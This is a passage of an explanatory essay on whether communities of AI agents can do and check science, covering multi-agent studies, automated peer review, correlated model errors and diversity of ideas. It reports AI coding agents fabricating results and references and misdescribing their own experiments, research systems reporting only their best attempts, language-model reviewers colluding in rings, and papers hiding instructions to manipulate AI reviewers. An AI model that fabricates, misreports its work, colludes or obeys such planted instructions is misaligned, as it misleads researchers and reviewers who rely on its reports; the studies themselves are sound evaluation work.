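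Neither of these news accounts gives computing figures for the two systems, so they provide no reason to assume that both used the same amount. Nearly 2,000 agents will have used far more computing than the single agent, unless it had an exceptionally long run. The result is good evidence that dividing the work and using more computing together produce better-supported reports, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

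A single program could also have worked through the genes in turn, starting afresh for each one. If every agent had needed the full 32 minutes, this would have taken about 43 days. Using many agents clearly saved time, but the agents did not debate or review one another's work, so the case provides little evidence about the benefits of a community with rules.

Some findings do require comparing reports. In one part of the brain, disrupting the gene Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes that neurons use to communicate, while disrupting its partner Tsc1 did not have the same effect. An agent that looked only at Tsc2 could not have noticed this difference. Combining the reports into one atlas makes such comparisons possible, which provides some of the benefit that supporters of a single model see in keeping everything together.

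The company estimates that people would take months to a year to do the same work if they did the tasks one after another. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* points out that no human team did the work for comparison, and that the biologists' preferences do not measure accuracy. The leads still need laboratory tests.

### Teams that hold meetings

The Virtual Lab, which James Zou and collaborators at Stanford described in *Nature* in 2025, works more like a research group. One agent acts as the principal investigator and leads meetings with specialist agents and a critic. The team designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. Two of them looked promising in laboratory tests.

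Few agent teams can show a physical result like that. But all 92 designs came from the team, so the tests cannot show whether one agent with the same protein-modelling programs would have done as well. The researchers also remarked that their agents were too agreeable. This weakens the case for meetings in particular, because a critic agent that gives in easily uses more computing but adds little criticism.

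Zou also found that adding a critic to a conversation with GPT-4o raised the model's score on graduate-level science tests by a couple of percentage points, according to a 2025 feature in Nature. The critic also improved answers in some practical cases, such as planning radiotherapy. Many upgrades to a better base model have raised test scores by more than the critic did.

Google's Co-Scientist relies more on competition than on discussion to reach agreement. Its agents generate hypotheses, and a model judges them in pairs in a tournament, sometimes after a simulated debate. The winner's rating rises, as in chess. Other agents refine or combine the highest-rated ideas, and the new versions enter the tournament too.

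Experts rated the novelty and impact of Co-Scientist's ideas slightly higher than those of Gemini 2.0 or OpenAI's o1 used alone. Co-Scientist's tournament takes many calls to a model, while an ordinary chatbot answer takes one, so even this small lead may come partly from extra computing. A single system could also generate many ideas and rank them the same way. The ratings measure how good the ideas look to a judge, but only an experiment can show whether most biomedical hypotheses are right.

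### Which tasks favour many agents

What matters most is whether a task has separable parts. A useful test is whether somebody could write the instructions for each part before work begins. This was possible for the genes in the mouse-brain study and largely possible for the financial reports, but not for Minecraft, where each action depends on the state left by the previous one. Difficulty is a poor guide, because Kim and colleagues scored the financial and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex.

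Many agents also help when there is too much material for one model's context window. At 6,000 words each, 700 papers would run to more than four million words, and a model that can accept a long text may still use it poorly. How much the extra agents help depends on whether their summaries keep what the reader needs. Someone who wants to know which papers mention cholesterol can rely on summaries, but a contradiction between two papers may lie in details that both summaries omit.

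Variety is useful when answers are easy to check. On 1,175 of Tran and Kiela's harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 33% right alone and 29% right in the sequential team, but the team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. A perfect checker that chose between their answers would have reached 39%, but both would have had to run. Without such a checker, nobody knows which 72 answers to take from the team, so it is better to use the single agent throughout.

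Many research projects combine work that is easy to divide with work that is not. In the battery research that Bisht and colleagues discuss, many agents could divide up the work of screening materials, but a single agent would be better at explaining why a promising material fails in the laboratory.

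## Whether automated peer review can catch the errors

In Tran and Kiela's test, nobody could have told which of the team's answers to keep without a checker. An agent community has the same problem with any paper that neither a scoring program nor a proof checker can assess, so it has to rely on reviewers.

Suppose reviewers accept a fraction s of sound papers and a fraction f of unsound ones. Review then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by s/f. If 20% of submissions are sound, s is 0.8 and f is 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and half of the accepted papers are sound. If s equals f, accepted papers are no more likely to be sound than submissions, and later agents build on the same share of mistakes. The optimists expect a community to correct its members' errors, which requires s/f to be well above 1.

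### From reading a paper to running its code

In the simplest automated review, one model reads a paper and returns a score with comments. A panel has several models do this separately and combines their verdicts. More elaborate systems work in stages. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reviewed 22,977 papers for the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run Python to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised its draft review before finishing.

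These are all forms of manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer reads the paper without inspecting or running the code and data behind it. Artifact review includes that step. Replication may also expose a mistake that re-running the original code would only reproduce. Even when a program checks a proof, somebody must still confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

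Researchers usually test automated reviewers by planting errors in real papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the text in its second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. The table covers eight of the twelve reviewers they tested. "Brief" instructions were one sentence asking for a referee report, and "detailed" ones ran to 978 lines.

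| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, brief instructions | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, brief instructions | 11.9% | 11.1% |
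| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a review system that divides the work among specialized components. One reads the cited papers, one checks equations with computer algebra, one tests numbers with Python, and a group of models looks for other problems. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It helped that Skepthical's rules required fetching the cited papers, since Claude Code could have fetched them too but never did.

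Skepthical's overall lead over a single model is less secure. With a more concise version of the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors, almost level with Skepthical. Skepthical makes more model calls and uses models from three companies.

The way a system reads made a clearer difference in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which covers papers from eight fields. The best system was OpenAIReview, which comes from a University of Chicago laboratory, not OpenAI. It goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5 it found 71.6% of planted errors, against 59.8% when GPT-5.5 received the paper in a single prompt. The same procedure improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, from 31.0% to 55.8%, close to GPT-5.5's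 single-prompt result. Because the procedure calls the model many times, extra computing may explain part of the gain.

A system called "coarse", which gives each section of a paper to a separate agent, found fewer errors than a single prompt did with each of the four models that Nguyen and colleagues tried. The system also filters its comments before delivering them, which may explain some of the difference.

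Omissions are especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility that some measures were missing. This is a serious weakness because selective reporting is a form of omission.

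False alarms matter too, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their reviewers clean copies of the papers, and had other models and checking programs assess the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A community that rejected papers because of such objections would lose a lot of sound work.

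Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones. Planted errors also test only part of a reviewer's job, since a paper can be free of errors and still not be worth publishing.

### Scoring real submissions

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, tested AI reviewers on whole papers whose first authors were also AI systems. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that they received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 then went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

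The AI reviewers agreed only moderately about which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers. They also differed in severity, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human expert by an average of 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale.

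Gemini's reviews also overpraised papers. One described a paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the good results. The AI reviewers did catch some contradictions within papers, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

The organisers used separate programs to look for other problems. One searched the web for each cited work and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the complete submissions. Another found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) confirms that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

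Human experts saw only the papers that the AI reviewers scored highest, so the results give some idea of how many weak papers got through the first round, but not of how many good ones were rejected.

### What a manuscript can hide

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has to trust that the authors did what they describe. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by having three coding agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which found 41% of the planted errors in astrophysics, scored the manuscripts on a ten-point scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45. Human submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference averaged 5.42 from the same reviewer, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate.

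Three agents then reviewed each paper with access to its code, logs and results. Zhang and colleagues also audited the papers by hand and found three main faults: fabricated results, experiments too small to support the claims, and experiments that departed from the plan.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
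| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code scored half a point higher than Codex when only the manuscripts were reviewed, but the two scored almost the same when the code and logs were also available. A community that allocated computing time by manuscript score would therefore favour Claude Code, even though Claude Code misreported its own work in its papers six times as often as Codex. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

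Access to the code explains only part of the drop in scores, because the artifact reviews also used different reviewers and instructions. Nobody put the human ICLR papers through artifact review, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. The mismatches are stronger evidence because they show directly that many of the agents' papers misdescribed the work.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the manuscript-only reviewer on 200 ICLR papers with known decisions. They inferred from its comments that it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. If we treat ICLR's decisions as correct, s/f is about 1.5. At ICLR's acceptance rate of roughly 32%, only 41% of the papers that this reviewer accepted would be ones that ICLR also accepted.

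Some faults leave no trace in the manuscript. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four kinds in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2:

- choosing convenient benchmarks
- letting test data leak into training
- choosing flattering measures of success
- reporting only the best of many attempts

They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

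When Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose four of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of runs. AI Scientist-v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it was given the best previous scores, and 18% when it was not.

To detect leaks, the researchers secretly gave some test examples the wrong label. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a program that has learned the true rule should score about 80%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. Neither system cheated in this way. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated, and some of the resulting papers did not mention it. The researchers did not find that either system deliberately chose flattering measures, though some choices of measure were arbitrary.

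Both systems favoured whichever attempt had the best test score. Luo and colleagues showed this by reversing the test scores of five finished experiments, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The systems' internal scoring still favoured high test scores.

Reporting only the best of several programs inflates results, as it did in Schmidgall and Moor's experiment. Suppose 20 programs each have a true accuracy of 70% on a test of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score nearly 73% on average. If the paper reports only that program, readers can't correct for the luck.

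Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether such faults were present. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance. An agent community could require every author to file logs and code, but even with those the model was right only 74% of the time.

### Critics who give in

Adding reviewers helps less if they adopt one another's mistakes. The Virtual Lab's developers had noticed that their agents were too agreeable, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) measured the effect of this conformity. Groups of three small models answered questions separately, then twice read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers compared the majority answer before and after this debate.

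Debate between language models lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of model group and question set, although many of the changes were small. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on exam questions from many subjects. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to do so when no other model agreed with them. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a reward did not help. Debate did raise accuracy for six of the ten groups on school mathematics problems, perhaps because the steps of a calculation are easier to check.

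These were weak models answering quiz questions, so the results may not carry over to strong models reviewing papers. Scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model tested, changed by less than a point on every question set. Having reviewers submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's, as the judges in Research City do, is still an easy precaution.

### Reviewers who help their allies

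Reviewers who also submit papers have a motive to cheat. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference in which some language-model reviewers were told to form rings and bid to review one another's papers. This more than doubled their success in being assigned those papers. They then scored them about two points higher, out of ten, than honest reviewers did. The effect on the conference as a whole was modest. The simulation measures the damage collusion would do, but it doesn't show how likely agents are to collude, because these agents were following instructions.

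In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which 50 agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five. Any reviewer could mark down a rival, and ring members could also mark up an ally, at a small risk of punishment. Ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked down outsiders in 75% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings.

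A ring can gain from marking down outsiders, because rejecting an outsider's paper may make room for any member's. But ring members still marked down outsiders 39% of the time when the researchers told them to care only about their own papers. Agents running on Qwen3.7-Flash showed a smaller difference, 30% against 13%, which narrowed to 26% against 15% under the same instruction.

Random assignment makes collusion difficult in a large community. If a paper gets R reviewers at random from a pool of A people that includes its author and m of the author's allies, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is Rm/(A − 1). With 4 reviewers, 19 allies and a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0076, so fewer than one paper in a hundred reaches an ally.

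Letting reviewers bid for papers removes this protection. If each of m allies bids for a paper and each bid succeeds with probability π, the probability that at least one ally reviews it is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool. With 19 allies and a π of 10%, that is at least 86%. Human conferences use bids partly to match papers with experts. Copies of a general model can review papers in many fields, so an agent community needs bidding less and could draw on a much larger pool of reviewers.

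### How well human reviewers do

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent some submissions to two independent committees. According to Li and colleagues, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the accepted list would have changed if the review had been repeated. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

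These figures allow a rough comparison with the manuscript-only reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested. If both committees accepted a quarter of the papers and disagreed on 23%, the second accepted 54% of the papers the first accepted and 15% of those it rejected. That gives an s/f of about 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the automated reviewer. The two ratios come from different conferences, and a stricter threshold might improve the automated reviewer's, but the comparison suggests that a human committee predicts another committee's verdict considerably better than this system does.

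Zhang and colleagues' comparison is biased against the automated reviewer. They found that human scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by 1.52 points, while the automated reviewer's differed by only 0.25. But ICLR had used the human scores to help decide which papers to accept, so some of the 1.52-point gap was guaranteed.

Machines seem better than human reviewers at finding specific errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The best automated reviewers of 2026 find around 70% to 80% of planted errors. The tests used different papers and errors, but the gap is very large.

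People involved in AAAI-26 had a similar impression. In 5,834 survey responses, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). But they also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 49% said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 47% said it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so it measures opinion more than accuracy.

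Purely human reviews are also getting harder to find for comparison. At the 2026 ICML conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were forbidden to use language models admitted using one. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that a detection program classified only 52% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, though such programs make mistakes.

Human reviewers seldom examine logs and code either, so they would miss many of the faults that Luo and colleagues looked for. If an agent community required artifact review, it would check its papers more thoroughly than most conferences do. It might need that extra scrutiny, because the papers from Claude Code and Kimi Code often misreported their results.

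## Whether the systems differ enough from one another

Adding a reviewer improves a community's checking only if the new reviewer sometimes catches mistakes the others miss. Human reviewers do this fairly often because they have trained in different places and read different papers. Copies of one language model have identical training, and models from rival companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may miss the same mistakes. This similarity could also limit the range of ideas they propose, since a thousand agents pursuing the same idea explore no more than one would.

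### What independent errors are worth

The classic argument for asking many judges is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each member of a group has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

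Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Having reviewers submit their verdicts separately stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't remove these shared causes of error.

Common causes also limit how accurate a large group can become. Suppose that agents are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the published evidence is misleading. A single agent is right 64% of the time overall. As more agents vote, the majority becomes right on nearly all of the ordinary questions but wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

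A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much correlation reduces the benefit of averaging several judgments. Suppose n judges each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent judges equivalent to the group.

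With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. However many judges join, the figure never exceeds 1/r, which is also about 3.3. (The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for majority votes.)

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, where the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

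Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if each member had kept its own error rate but made its errors independently of the others. The estimate accounts for some questions being harder than others for all members.

| Task | Independent judges the panel is worth | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Estimate with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
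| The same task with different sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks, but a community would need some questions with known answers to identify that judge. On the main task, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

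By the same measure, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the first three tasks. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer on those tasks was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake shared by most of them counted as correct. The result for the models is more secure, since the fourth task had fixed answers and the panel of models was worth even fewer independent judges there.

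In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably exceed 33% too. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, because models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong.

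The most accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is more worrying for a community, because replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may improve the reviewing but make the remaining mistakes overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The marking models gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

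### Whether models propose different ideas

In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's 2024 experiment, 5% of the generated research ideas were not duplicates. That was still about 200 ideas, more than most laboratories could test, but new ones appeared less often as the list grew. The experiment used a single model, so the obvious remedy was to ask several models.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give different answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from more than 70 models, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts score 1 if their lists point in the same direction, and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

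Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, so changing the model added little variety. Two models from the same company produced the same motto for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores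 suggest.

They also counted metaphors directly and found that 80% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models used a river. Nobody knows whether that is a failing, because neither study has a human comparison and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

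Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses that would extend each of 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. For materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different providers. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

They then estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, since all hypotheses about one paper share its vocabulary, so the true numbers may be higher. But the same measure was used for one model and for ten, so the comparison is still fair evidence that mixing models adds only modest variety.

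### What scientists made of the ideas

The largest study of AI-generated hypotheses, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. Bao, Wu and colleagues extracted the research problem from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing those in the preprints. They then asked the scientists who wrote each preprint to rate five of the models' hypotheses. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and how willing they were to adopt it.

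Models that answer without first reasoning at length proposed similar hypotheses. Reasoning models differed more, both from those models and from one another. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. Bao and colleagues found no robust difference in breadth between reasoning models and people, so the evidence does not establish that current models overall propose a narrower range of hypotheses than people do.

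Every model, however, proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors did. A null hypothesis states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. People do not propose them often either, and journals publish few, which probably explains why models trained on the literature seldom produce them. A community of such models would be slow to rule out false leads, no matter how varied its other hypotheses were.

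Second, the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and a high rating for probability raised their willingness to adopt an idea about two and a half times as much as a high rating for novelty did. Social scientists tolerated more risk than biologists and medical researchers did. Senior social scientists were the most reluctant to adopt the models' ideas, and those ideas did get their lowest quality ratings in social science.

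Bao and colleagues also found that automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. No general model's ratings correlated with theirs above 0.35, and most ratings fell slightly above the middle of the scale. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better. In biology, it picked the idea that a scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of pairs. Human conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, but that is a different task, so the comparison is loose.

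Each scientist saw the five most distinct hypotheses for their paper, so the ratings cover a more varied selection than a model would normally produce. This does not affect the findings about similarity and null hypotheses, which come from all the generated text.

### When sharing makes a community more alike

Even members who start with different views can lose those differences by sharing results. Zollman (2007) studied this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, using a model in which scientists choose between two methods, such as two treatments for a disease. A scientist learns about a method only when somebody tries it. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of their contacts.

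If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky trials of the better method can persuade the whole community to drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If scientists see only some of their colleagues' results, a few are likely to miss the unlucky trials and keep using the method, and their later successes can persuade the others to return to it. Communities with fewer connections were more reliable in some conditions, but they took longer to agree.

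A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose three groups each run a pilot study of a new method, and each study has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer. If the groups pool their results and follow the majority result, they abandon a good method 10% of the time. If each group follows only its own study, all three abandon it 0.8% of the time. When the method is bad, though, the pooled groups keep working on it 10% of the time, while at least one of the separate groups does so 49% of the time.

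Lazer and Friedman's 2007 model produces a similar result for problems with many possible solutions. Simulated people copy the best solution among their contacts, or try a small change to their own if no contact has a better one. When everyone is connected, an early success spreads at once, everyone works on versions of it, and progress stalls. Less connected groups improve more slowly but end up with better solutions.

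*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined Zollman's claim and found that the advantage of having fewer connections depends on the details of the model and does not hold for every kind of problem. A real community can't easily tell which kind of problem it faces. A more robust finding across such models is that communities benefit from pursuing several approaches for a while.

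It matters that the variety is temporary. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that stubbornness can preserve variety as well as limited communication does, but scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected never settled on the better method. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also warns that ways of preserving variety can delay agreement on a theory that works.

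### Human science also follows the crowd

Human fields often converge too early even without software, as the ulcer research did. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey favoured familiar ideas, which suggests a community of agents could become narrower if it funded only proposals that human experts liked.

AI may be making human science more uniform too, in which case agents would need less diversity to match it. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues, who analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Yet with AI use, the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

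The fall of 4.63% is small compared with the increase in output, and much of the AI used in those papers was older than today's language models. The scientists who adopted AI may also have already differed from those who didn't. They may have chosen topics with plenty of data because those topics suited the tools, and a community of agents would have the same incentive.

Bao and colleagues looked for a similar trend in 39 million papers published between 2010 and 2025. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts that reported no null result had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits their finding about models and null hypotheses, though other changes in publishing since 2022 could have contributed.

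### Which remedies work

Singer and Garzino Demo expect mixing base models to be the most helpful remedy, but the measured gains are small. In Bisht and colleagues' test, using ten models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than for the original panel of nine. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, although they came from different companies. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

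Changing how the votes were combined did not solve the problem either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their past accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent judges.

All the models in these tests learned from broadly similar text in broadly similar ways. Singer and Garzino Demo also propose combining language models with systems that work differently, such as programs that follow explicit logical rules. Such systems might make quite different mistakes, but neither Kohli nor Bisht and colleagues tested any.

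Assigned roles are easier to set up, but the evidence for them is weaker. Research City gives its lead agents roles, but its builders have reported no comparison with agents that have none. Schaeffer and colleagues tested something close to a role by telling models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A role therefore seems to make a model produce its most common idea less often, without adding many new ones.

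Longer reasoning makes models' ideas more varied but their judgements more alike. In Bao and colleagues' study, reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses. But when Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, their errors became slightly more alike, and the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges instead of 2.2. Builders might therefore use reasoning models to generate hypotheses, but they should not expect the same models to check them independently.

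Keeping agents apart preserves variety only if they already differ. In Zollman's model, limited communication preserves differences in what scientists believed at the start, but copies of one AI model start with the same beliefs. Experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues support this, since their isolated agents often repeated one another's work. Communication can therefore increase variety among near-identical agents.

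Delayed sharing is a compromise between these two findings. Station uses it for new agents, which have some differences to preserve because they run on different base models. Du and Chung did not measure how much the delay contributed to Station's results.

A community could also share all its results but change which ones its members copy. In simulations in *Better than Best*, members who copied a random solution better than their own could outperform members who always copied the best one available. This would be easy to try on a site like EinsteinArena, where agents see a ranked list of solutions and naturally start from the top. The advantage is that no results are hidden, but the evidence so far comes from simulated agents that follow simple rules.

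The case for giving agents different evidence is stronger, because it removes one shared cause of their errors. Agents that run separate experiments, or have records of different failed ones, have information that their shared training could not have provided. The benefit depends on the agents acting on what they find.

The most promising addition for checking is a test that does not rely on a language model's judgement, such as a proof checker or a laboratory measurement. Kohli's panel of nine similar models is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges by the formula for correlated judges, and adding any number of similar models would raise that to at most 2.6. Adding one equally accurate check with independent errors would raise it to about 3.2, if the community gave that check enough weight.

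The ulcer research shows how much a change of method can matter. The 1954 study that seemed to rule out bacteria examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have given the same result. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 after using a different stain.

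## The view that people are still needed to choose the questions

Changing the stain was a small technical step, but somebody also had to believe that bacteria in the stomach were worth investigating, and most specialists had stopped believing that decades earlier. Some people expect agents to master the technical side of research but not this kind of judgement. They think a community of agents can run the experiments, write the papers and check one another's code, but people must decide which questions are worth asking and what the answers mean.

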